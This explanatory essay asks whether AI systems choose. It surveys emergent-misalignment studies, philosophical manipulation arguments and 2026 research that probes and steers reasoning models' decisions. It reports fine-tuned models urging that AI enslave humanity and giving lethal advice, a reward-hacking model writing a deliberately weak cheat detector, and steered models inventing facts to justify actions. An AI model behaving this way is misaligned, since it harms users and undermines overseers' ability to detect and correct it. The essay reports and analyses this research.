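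The proof is by contradiction. It starts with a network that finds repeated items in a list by sorting the list and comparing neighbouring items. Anyone who could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4 could use the method to compress many of these networks into a single network too small to do their work.

To prove its result about matrices, the OpenAI model had to show something else that nobody knew, that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats grows faster than the list does. Computer scientists had wanted a result of this kind since the early 1970s. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it while reading the paper. OpenAI had not announced it, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had spotted it before publication. Infobae adds that he thinks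 it may be more important than the result about matrices.

Lovelace's remark doesn't fit this case very well, because nobody at OpenAI knew the steps of the proof and so nobody could have written them out for the model. The developers did know how to order the model to look for proofs, but a professor also knows how to order a student to look for one, and we don't usually conclude that the student can't originate anything.

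But a result can be new to everyone without being evidence of much intelligence. A program that wrote out every possible proof in order of length would reach this one eventually, and its programmer would understand exactly what it was doing. Such a program would take far too long to be useful, so OpenAI's model can't have worked that way. It must have passed over a huge number of unpromising approaches, which suggests that it was selecting between approaches, but not that it had any say in what to aim at. Samuel could point out that the model, like his checkers program, found a brilliant way of doing what people had built it to do.

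### Aims that the makers did not intend

In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it fills his warehouses with bottles he can't sell. The factory's aim is still the one he gave it. Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Trained models pose a further problem because they can acquire aims that nobody put into them, even by mistake.

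The best-known evidence is a phenomenon called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow kind of bad thing makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When they then asked the model about things unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave advice that could have killed the person who took it. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers like these about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

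Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not behave badly elsewhere, so bad code alone isn't enough to produce the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant in the original examples is harming somebody who trusted it.

Later researchers found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, and in models with only half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. The model misbehaved more when they strengthened this pattern, and a misaligned model behaved better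 when they weakened it.

The model studied in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, did more than talk like a villain. It had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and when the researchers later asked it to help write a program for detecting cheats, it sometimes wrote one designed to work badly. This makes it harder to maintain that a model that talks like a villain is only talking and has no aims of its own. If the researchers told the model in the study during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour didn't follow. AI companies have also published incidents in which their agents acted against their makers' wishes.

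These results count against Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are always its programmer's or derived from them. He could reply that they are still derived, since the programmer specified the training procedure. But then "derived from the programmer's intentions" would mean only "caused by something the programmer did". In that sense, a burglar's intention to steal may be derived from his mother's intentions, even if she never wanted him to steal.

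A machine can have an aim that nobody intended without having chosen it. A boy whose parents try to teach him to be careful with money may grow up to be a miser without his parents wanting it or him deciding on it. Likewise, Betley's model didn't choose its unintended aims, and models don't choose any preferences that appear by themselves as they grow larger.

### Revising one's own aims

A machine that could question and revise its own aims would have something close to reflective choice, but there is much less evidence that a machine can do this. Turing thought that machines would soon be able to observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own programs, but only to achieve "some purpose" more effectively. Wiener described how a chess player can improve at several levels, by changing her tactics, her strategy, the general considerations behind her strategy, and her view of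 how many old games are still worth learning from. A machine could improve at all of these levels without evaluating whether to play chess.

Emergent misalignment isn't evidence of self-revision either. The models' aims changed because researchers adjusted the models' weights. Similarly, a man who becomes reckless because someone slipped a drug into his coffee hasn't revised his attitude to risk.

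Suppose Omar's agent finds him a very cheap coach, then reads that the company makes its drivers work illegally long hours. It asks Omar whether he would pay £12 more to travel with another company. The agent has questioned part of its task, but it has done so because of something else it already treats as important, such as his safety. Now suppose it notices that it keeps recommending the cheapest option to people who would rather be comfortable. It concludes that it has been too concerned with price and writes a note to prioritise price less in future. If the note affects its later bookings, the agent has revised one of the motives it acts on, even though its model weights haven't changed. People do something similar when they leave themselves reminders.

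An agent that judged its own concern with price would have a modest form of reflective choice. But the standard it used would presumably have come from its training, so somebody may object that its makers were still in charge.

### If somebody else made you who you are

Philosophers have examined this objection by imagining people who were designed. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele describes a goddess called Diana who lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She can work out how to bring it about because she knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe. She assembles a zygote inside a woman, atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring about the event. Ernie has a normal life and is sensible and self-controlled. When the time comes, he thinks carefully, decides, and does exactly what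 Diana planned.

Mele's zygote argument has two premises:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, Ernie doesn't differ in any important way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

It follows that nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely. Mele doesn't commit himself to this conclusion, but he thinks compatibilists need an answer to it.

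Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion in four stages. In each of his cases, a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons, and Plum meets all the usual compatibilist conditions. He isn't acting on an irresistible impulse, he endorses the desire that moves him, and he would have acted differently if he had seen good enough reasons to. The cases differ in how Plum comes to reason so selfishly:

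1. Neuroscientists can control his brain by a kind of radio, and they press a button that makes him reason selfishly just before he decides.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a universe where determinism is true.

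Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that the case where they programmed him at birth is not relevantly different, and so on through the rest of his cases. The best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible, according to Pereboom, is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision, and this is still true when his upbringing was ordinary.

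Our reaction may depend on the neuroscientists, because people dislike the idea of being controlled by someone else. Pereboom therefore suggests replacing them with a machine that came into existence by chance and has the same effect on Plum. He thinks Plum still wouldn't be responsible. If he is right, Plum's lack of freedom doesn't depend on there being a designer.

Galen Strawson's regress argument applies with or without a designer, and whether or not determinism is true. Nobody chooses the values from which she makes her first choices, whatever their source. This holds even if chance helped form them, since nobody chooses a random event. The same is true of a language model, whose decisions go back to its training, and whose training goes back to decisions its developers made because of how *they* were. The series passes through other people's choices, but it ends, as it does for everyone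 else, in something nobody chose.

### Three ways to answer

Michael McKenna accepts that the designed agent may be free. In *A Hard-Line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008), he agrees with Pereboom that there is no relevant difference between the cases, but he starts with the one in which Plum had an ordinary upbringing. It isn't obvious that this Plum lacks responsibility, unless we have already decided that determinism rules out responsibility, so it isn't obvious in the other cases either. McKenna only has to show that we can't be sure Plum isn't free.

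This is more persuasive for Ernie than for the Plum whose neuroscientists press a button. If we met Ernie, he would be a man with old friends and a few regrets, who changes his mind when somebody gives him a good reason to. It would be strange to stop arguing with him because we had found out about Diana. But if neuroscientists can make Plum selfish at any moment by pressing a button, it is harder to regard the result as Plum's decision.

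A different answer is that a responsible person must have the right kind of history. In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) discuss Susan Wolf's objection to theories like Frankfurt's. Wolf argues that someone can get a complete set of values of her own from psychological conditioning or a terribly deprived childhood, and yet not seem responsible for them. In their own book, *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza require that a person has come to "own" the way she makes decisions. She does this by learning from suitable evidence, usually as a child, that her choices affect the world and that other people can fairly praise or blame her for them.

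A view of oneself as responsible wouldn't count if neuroscientists had implanted it. Nor would it count if developers simply trained a model to describe itself as responsible for its mistakes. A model that came to the same view by seeing what happened when it made mistakes might come closer to meeting the requirement. But the requirement doesn't exclude everyone who was designed. Ernie, whom Diana designed, grew up among people who praised and blamed him, and he could have learned to see himself as responsible the way anybody else does. Fischer has argued that Ernie can be responsible, because Diana's intentions make no difference to the kind of life he went on to have.

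Wolf thought that a person's history wasn't the main thing. As Fischer and Ravizza explain, she saw that a person isn't her own ultimate source if something made her what she is, but if nothing did, it is hard to see why the result would be any more to her credit. The independence some people want would also require being able to choose for no reason even when one has a good reason, and Wolf saw little point in that. She thought a responsible person needs to be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. To persuade us that a person could have this ability even if God had planned everything, she tells a story in which God creates the best possible world that contains responsible agents. Fischer and Ravizza doubt that the story should reassure us as much as Wolf hopes. But if she is right, whether a model can recognise good reasons and act on them matters much more than who gave it that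 ability.

The simplest answer is that humans don't choose their upbringing either. Some parents plan their child's character in detail, picking the school, banning television and arranging violin lessons, and sometimes the child turns out as they wanted. We don't normally say that a woman makes fewer choices because her parents' plan succeeded. So people who use Strawson's or Pereboom's arguments to deny that a machine could choose must say the same about themselves. This doesn't refute Strawson or Pereboom, who would say that the woman isn't responsible in the sense they care about, whether or not the plan succeeded.

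AI developers also have much less foresight than Diana. She knew what Ernie would do thirty years in advance, whereas it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI knew what their model had proved when they published it. If a designer's foresight is what takes away freedom, Mele's argument applies less strongly to current models than to Ernie. But it would be odd if a company could make its model freer by training it carelessly. The models with emergent misalignment did things their original developers never planned, and this doesn't seem to have given them any more control over themselves.

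A designer's intentions can matter for other reasons. Suppose Omar learns that the company behind his agent trained it to prefer coach firms that pay a commission. The agent may still compare the coaches, and would still have picked another if its assessment had come out differently. But Omar should trust its advice less, because it weighed the options partly for somebody else's benefit. He should be just as careful with advice from a cousin whose parents own a coach firm and who grew up believing its coaches are the best in England.

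## When an AI model reasons before acting, does the reasoning decide?

If Omar suspects that a commission influenced his agent, he will probably start by reading what it wrote before it booked. Many agents now run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Omar's agent might have written that the later coach would leave him only ten minutes to cross the city, so the earlier one was safer.

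If this reasoning led the agent to book the earlier coach, Omar can learn why from the text. But the agent may have chosen that coach before it wrote anything, and the text may only argue for a choice already made. In 2026, several groups of researchers tried to find out which of these happens.

### Reading a decision and pushing it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it turns all the text so far, including the request and its own output, into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers at any point, so they can look for signs of a decision after the model has processed the request but before it has written any reasoning.

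Researchers can look for a model's decision in its activations by training a *probe*, a simple classifier. They record the activations for many requests, note what the model eventually did each time, and find the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two outcomes. If the same weights work on new requests, the activations contained information about what the model was going to do.

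It doesn't follow that the model used this information. A barometer predicts rain, but nobody can stop the rain by moving the needle. To test whether a pattern of activity makes a difference, researchers use *steering*. They average the activations from requests where the model went on to act in a certain way, subtract the average from requests where it didn't, and add some multiple of the result while the model is running:

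new activations = old activations + (strength × difference)

If the model now acts differently, the pattern probably has some influence on what it does.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to two openly available reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They gave each model a request and a list of tools, such as a weather service, and the model had to decide whether to call a tool or reply without one. The requests came from two collections, When2Call and BFCL, which made four combinations of model and collection.

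They scored their probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three.

The scores dipped about 5 percent of the way through the models' reasoning, then climbed back to almost 1 by the end. The decision a probe read at the beginning matched the one it read at the end more than 80 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision.

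High scores are less surprising when the request makes the choice of tool obvious. If somebody asks for the weather in Quintana Roo and the list of tools includes a weather service, almost anyone could predict that the model will call it. The probe may be partly detecting that the request matches the tool.

Steering is harder to explain away. This table gives the percentage of decisions that changed when the researchers used their strongest steering on 100 requests at a time:

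| Model and collection | Steered towards calling a tool | Steered away from calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

The researchers also steered the model along an unrelated direction, taken from a task about whether statements are true or false. This changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model's activations.

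In one case, a user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only tool available to Qwen3-4B adjusted the volume. The probe estimated the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, the model reasoned that it could change the volume but could not play a song, and it told the user so. When the researchers steered it towards calling a tool, it again noted that the request was about music and the tool was about volume, but it concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and did so.

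Steering the model away from tools could also muddle its reasoning, but in the opposite direction. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model normally called a search tool after five sentences of reasoning. With steering, it went back and forth over whether it needed the state as well as the city, wrote almost three times as much, and then asked the user for more details.

Two other language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on a description for 58 of the When2Call requests where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts or guesses about the user's wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

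The steering results don't show that these models decide first and make up their reasons afterwards. The researchers calculated the steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model reasoned and acted. The steering may have changed an early decision, influenced each sentence of the reasoning, or changed the action directly. One of their results suggests that the reasoning mattered. The strongest steering towards tools changed 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call when the model reasoned, but only 29 percent when it ran without reasoning. That difference would be hard to explain if the reasoning did nothing.

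### Answers that settle early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tracked decisions without reading activations. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, inserted a marker that ends the reasoning, and recorded the answer the model then gave. Across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

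The average combines very different results for different tasks. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer at every point, from before the first sentence of its reasoning to after the last, in 97.7 percent of cases when it had to select a tool, but in only 19.4 percent when it had to solve a mathematical problem with a numerical answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied something close to tool selection, so their results may come from one of the kinds of task in which reasoning makes the least difference.

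An answer given under pressure isn't always a decision either. If a friend had insisted in March on knowing whether Omar was going to the wedding, he might have said yes, and he did go in the end. It doesn't follow that he had decided by March, or that he wasted April and May thinking about it. He might still have stayed away if he had come across a good reason to.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a similar method but left out cases where reasoning made little or no difference to the model's answer. In the remaining cases, the model's confidence in its final answer typically jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. One of Google's Gemma models often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68 percent.

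They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about hard math problems. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when they altered 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 percent when they altered the same share after it. The answer therefore depended on the reasoning before the boundary and very little on the reasoning after it, even though the later reasoning often included sentences in which the model appeared to be checking its answer.

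In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues compared how two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answered easy and hard questions. On questions that mostly required recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before another language model could work it out from the chain of thought. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's lead was smaller, and for DeepSeek-R1 the probe and the other language model improved at almost the same rate. The models backtracked or seemed to realise something almost entirely in answers where the probe also registered a large shift, so these moments were not usually just for show.

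People also produce reasoning they don't need. A student who is asked for the capital of France and told to show her working will write some, even though she already knew the answer.

### Decisions that form along the way

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a decision that their probes could hardly predict before the model reasoned. They gave Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of Qwen3-4B, conversations between several people and had it decide whether to speak up (for instance, because everyone had accepted an incorrect deadline) or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe of the model's activations scored 0.664 and a classifier given only the text of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing to what could be predicted from the text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

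The second score is weak evidence by itself, because the model has already written out its reasoning by then and the probe may be detecting what it wrote. But Mendi and Bent also tested the effect of interfering with the reasoning. When the model did not reason, it spoke up on 98.9 percent of the occasions when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 percent when it did.

What the model wrote made some difference to its decisions. To test whether it only needed to write *something* before it could decide sensibly, researchers replaced its reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, and compared this with keeping the first half of its real reasoning. Keeping the first half moved its decisions modestly but reliably back towards the ones it made with its full reasoning.

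In other systems, the content of the reasoning can matter much more. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that write out their reasoning about a scene and then choose an action. When they substituted incorrect reasoning but left the picture unchanged, the navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent. They also trained models to act first and explain afterwards, so the explanation couldn't cause the action. These models performed better.

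The drop in the navigation score shows that the driving model follows the reasoning it is given, even when that reasoning is wrong. But we can't conclude that the model's own reasoning usually changes its actions, because it may mostly recommend what the model would have done anyway.

### When a readable answer isn't a decision

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out another way to misread a probe. Just before a model writes the name of a possible answer, its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that name, and a probe may pick this up instead of a decision. Similarly, if a man read a menu aloud and considered each dish, a device that detected his next word would register "soup" just before he said it, even if he was about to reject the soup.

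Han and colleagues therefore trained two probes, one to predict the next answer the model would mention and one to predict its final answer. They tested both on logic puzzles that the model Qwen3.5-4B solved correctly, just before it mentioned a wrong answer. The probe for the next mention was right 96.6 percent of the time, and the probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing.

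They also replaced the activations at such a moment with activations from just before the model mentioned a different candidate. The model then mentioned that candidate instead in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer almost never changed.

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, Han and colleagues found the reverse. With Qwen3-8B and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the option the model would mention next, even before it had mentioned any. They could not establish which of the differences between the two experiments caused the reversal.

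Their objection is less of a problem for the earliest probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues, because a model that is about to write "The user said" isn't about to name a tool. But activations can contain information that has little effect on what a model does. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), for example, probes could predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning was correct, but steering the model along the probes' directions did not consistently improve the reasoning.

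### Prediction and commitment

Different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. It is often obvious whether a tool fits a request, but much less obvious whether to interrupt a conversation. Training matters too. After Mendi and Bent trained a copy of their model to give its decision directly, a probe could read that decision with a score of 0.997 as soon as the model had processed the conversation.

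Training a model to reason may have the opposite effect. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) prompted ordinary language models to think step by step. They found early answers in these models and could often change them by steering. In the one reasoning model they tested, steering had a negligible effect. They suggest that training had made this model's answers depend more on what it wrote. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Esakkiraja and colleagues could steer reasoning models.

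The studies also measure different things, and being able to predict a model's decision is different from finding that the model is already committed to it. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with three dots, the model usually gave the same answer. Its answer changed more often when they substituted mistaken reasoning that pointed the other way. In one task, the models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. For every model, misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers that were originally correct. Cox and colleagues say that the models seem to form an answer early but hold it "defeasibly". Hoffmann and Michon also described practical reasoning as defeasible, meaning that new information can undo it.

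Running the same request several times is another way to test for commitment. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues had four reasoning models respond ten times to each prompt in six tests, one of which looked at whether the model refused harmful requests. Depending on the model and the test, between 23 and 88 percent of prompts produced both kinds of behaviour. For those prompts, the model can't have been committed to one behaviour before it started to reason, because it started from the same prompt every time.

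A reason did not always settle the matter. With one prompt, a small model was 70 percent likely to comply if its reasoning happened to begin "Okay, so I need to", but only 40 percent likely if it began "Alright, so I need to". What the model wrote influenced its decision, but the difference between "okay" and "alright" is no reason to help somebody. The luck objection that philosophers raise against Kane seems to apply here too.

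When a model behaved the same way all ten times, Kortukov and colleagues infer that it had effectively decided before it reasoned. That doesn't follow, because ten people working out whether 391 is prime may all conclude that it isn't without having decided this before they found the factors.

Even when a model decides during its reasoning, it may do so early. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), four models had mostly settled whether to refuse a request in the first 20 percent of their reasoning, and the rest rarely changed the outcome.

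### Libet's clock and the swapped photographs

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about a similar question in people. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked volunteers to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot move around a clock face. The volunteers reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move, which put the urge, on average, about a fifth of a second before the movement. But electrodes on their scalps picked up a gradual build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began about a third of a second before the urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

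In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation. Activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and someone who has no reason to move at one moment rather than another may move when the drift crosses a threshold. If researchers line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them, they find a gradual rise, because they have selected the occasions when the activity rose far enough. On this account, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, not when the rise begins. The crossing happens much closer to the time that Libet's volunteers reported.

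Schurger's explanation gives us a human example of activity that precedes an action without committing anyone to it, but it doesn't carry over directly to the language models. Libet started from movements and examined the brain activity before them, whereas the probes for tool calls had to distinguish requests that led to a call from requests that didn't. Libet's volunteers were also only picking, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, since they had no reason to move now rather than a second later. A model deciding whether a volume control can play a song does have a reason to choose one answer over the other. Libet also compared brain activity with the time when people became aware of an urge, but we can't tell from a chain of thought when a model became aware of anything, or whether it ever did.

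The reasons that steered models gave for their tool calls resemble those people gave in a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. The researchers showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Usually they didn't notice, and explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

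In both experiments, a fluent explanation was poor evidence of what had caused the choice, so we shouldn't trust a person's or a model's explanation merely because it makes sense. But Johansson's experimenters swapped the photographs after people had chosen, whereas steering changed what the model did, and the model wrote its justification before it acted. Some of that invented reasoning may therefore have helped cause the tool call.

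Neither experiment shows that explanations are usually invented. A woman who received the photograph she had chosen and said she liked the smile may have been giving her real reason. When nobody was steering Qwen3-4B, it gave a good explanation for not playing "Baby Shark".

### Whose decision is an early decision?

Omar can't tell from the chain of thought alone whether it caused the booking, but an engineer could help him find out. She could change the sentence about the ten minutes and see whether the agent still books the earlier coach. She could also remove the commission. If that changes the booking, and money never came up in the chain of thought, Omar has learned that the commission affected the choice, which he couldn't have learned by reading.

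If she finds that the agent had settled on the earlier coach before it wrote anything, it may still have made a reasoned choice. By then it had processed Omar's deadline and both timetables, and it may have compared the coaches without writing the comparison down. It passes List's test of causal control if it would have settled on the later coach had that coach given Omar plenty of time. Similarly, a chess player who sees the right move at once and then spends five minutes checking it has still chosen the move for a reason.

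In *The relationship between free will and consciousness*, Asma (2022) defends a similar view about people. Someone who decides on Monday to cycle to work may cycle again on Friday without making a new decision, but it would be odd to say that only Monday's journey was up to her. People also stop at red lights for a reason without deliberating first. Asma thinks that whether an action is up to someone depends on whether she understands what she is doing, and why, while she does it. It is less clear that a language model meets this condition, and a chain of thought that is wrong about why the model acted would not be evidence that it does.

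Early decisions are more of a problem for reflective choice. If a model's reasoning only defended its first inclination, the model could not step back from an impulse and reject it, as Korsgaard thinks people can. Models do sometimes abandon their first answers, especially in mathematics, but this doesn't show that they can question their motives.

A steered decision is less plausibly the system's own than an early one. When researchers steered Qwen3-4B into turning up the volume, they did roughly what Pereboom's neuroscientists do to Plum when they press their button. Without steering, the model declined to call the tool, apparently because a volume control can't play a song. With steering, it mentioned the same fact and called the tool anyway. An early decision made without steering can still depend on such facts. If the model declined because it had no way of playing the song, then whether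 it decided before or after writing down its reasons makes little difference to whose decision it was.

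## Can reasoning ability be built without the ability to choose?

Engineers might be able to build something like a Weather Watcher, the imaginary creature that thinks about the weather and never acts, and some researchers are trying to. Others expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to be an agent. They may mean that nothing can reason without being an agent, that companies that build agents will beat companies that don't, or that the usual ways of training AI happen to produce goals. Only the first claim would show that the ability to think brings the ability to choose. If agents merely sell better, or if goals are a side effect of current training, someone could still build a reasoner that chooses nothing.

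### Thinking takes time

The best argument that reasoning itself requires choosing comes from computer science. A reasoner with limited time can't pursue every line of thought, so something has to determine which ones it pursues and when it stops.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a theory of how to do this in 1991. As *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) explains, the theory treats computations as actions that change what the reasoner knows. A computation is worth carrying out if it can be expected to improve the reasoner's eventual decision by more than it costs:

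value of computation = expected value of the best option after thinking − value of the best option now − cost of thinking

Suppose a chess player is short of time. She can make a safe move, A, which is worth 10, or sacrifice a knight, B, which is worth 16 if it works and 2 if it doesn't. She thinks these are equally likely, so B is worth 9 on average, and if she had to move now she would play A. If she first works out whether the sacrifice works, half the time she will find that it does and get 16, and half the time she will play A and get 10. That averages 13, so thinking gains her 3. She should think if using the time now would reduce her later prospects by 1, but play A at once if it would reduce them by 4.

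Thinking has value here only because it might change her move. If the sacrifice were worth either 9 or 5, she would play A whatever she discovered, so working it out would waste time. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the reasoner should stop and take the option that looks best when no computation has a positive value.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best possible series of computations is usually far too hard. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a shortcut, which is to value each computation as if the reasoner had to act straight after it. This can undervalue computations that are useful only in combination. Suppose the sacrifice works only if both of the opponent's possible replies fail, and each has an even chance of failing. If the player finds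 that one reply fails, the average value of the sacrifice rises from 5.5 to 9, which is still less than the 10 she gets from playing A. Under the shortcut, checking a single reply is therefore worthless. But if she checks both, she has one chance in four of finding a move worth 16, and otherwise she plays A. That gives her 11.5 on average, before subtracting anything for the effort of thinking.

### Is this more than selection?

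A reasoner that compares computations and runs the most valuable one is at least selecting among them. It may even be making reasoned choices, since it weighs how much each computation would help against the time it would take. If every reasoner with limited time had to do this, thinking would bring a kind of choosing.

A reasoner can have limited time without choosing how to use it. A child doing long division doesn't decide which step comes next, because the method fixes the order. A chess program may always examine captures first and stop after ten seconds. Its designer chose those rules after weighing their advantages and disadvantages, and the program only executes them.

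Even a reasoner that follows Russell and Wefald's theory has to do some things by rule. Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, so the chess player could ask whether the estimate is worth making, and then whether that question is worth asking. At some point she has to follow a habit without working out whether to follow it. Hoffmann and Michon thought that a person must end her own deliberation by giving some of her reasons more weight. A reasoner can end it more mechanically by using the value of computation, but only if it can put its options on a single scale, which Hoffmann and Michon's physician could not do.

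Choosing what to think about also doesn't give anyone influence over what happens. A spectator at the chess match can decide which line to examine next, but she can't move the pieces. To apply the theory to her, we have to replace the value of a better move with the value of a more accurate opinion.

This distinction is harder to draw for AI systems that use tools. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on systems that operate computer programs through their screens, applies the same cost-benefit analysis to reasoning, using tools and gathering evidence. It notes that not all of these are purely internal, because a system may have to interact with its environment to learn something, and a tool may both return information and carry out an action.

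### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps rather than an agent. Both tools and agents calculate which action would score highest, but a tool only displays the result, whereas an agent carries out the action. By this definition, the route planner on Omar's phone is a tool, and the system that booked his coach is an agent.

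Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that agents will outcompete AIs that only give advice, partly for economic reasons. Omar wants to get to Leeds, and an advisory AI would only tell him how. Human checking also limits speed. If it takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the process's speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

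Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking because they can choose what to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Suppose a machine has to find the melting point of an alloy, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. It may need about a thousand results if the temperatures are picked at random. If it can pick the temperatures itself, it can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range until it finds the answer, in about ten tests. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε).

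Gwern also argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always restrict itself to answering questions. This assumes, as Gwern admits, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

These arguments show that selecting computations is useful, but many of Gwern's examples involve no goals beyond the computation. An image classifier may spend more time on the blurry part of a photograph, but its only output is the label "cat". The machine testing the alloy picks temperatures, but it has no goal for how the metal will be used, and a technician could run the tests for it. Language models also learned a great deal by predicting text they had no part in choosing.

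The economic argument is stronger, and even people who dislike its conclusion accept much of it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more autonomous systems. This is evidence about what people will build, but it doesn't show that reasoning ability can't be built without the ability to choose.

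A planning tool might even recommend that its owner let it act as well as plan. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider all its owner's resources, including the tool itself. If Omar asked a clever enough planner how to get to Leeds, it might recommend that he let it do the booking, and he might well agree. The planner could recommend this without wanting him to agree.

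### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals, which he calls the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues think an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program that sorts pictures as accurately as it can has no such preference. The picture sorter would gain one if its makers counted mistakes about cats double. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, leave out the preferences, and act only by giving probabilities.

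The design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that would explain the observations, and an *inference machine* uses these theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ prior probability × probability of the data if the theory is true

The prior probability falls exponentially with the length of the theory, so simple theories start with an advantage. To answer a question, the system takes a weighted average of all the theories' answers.

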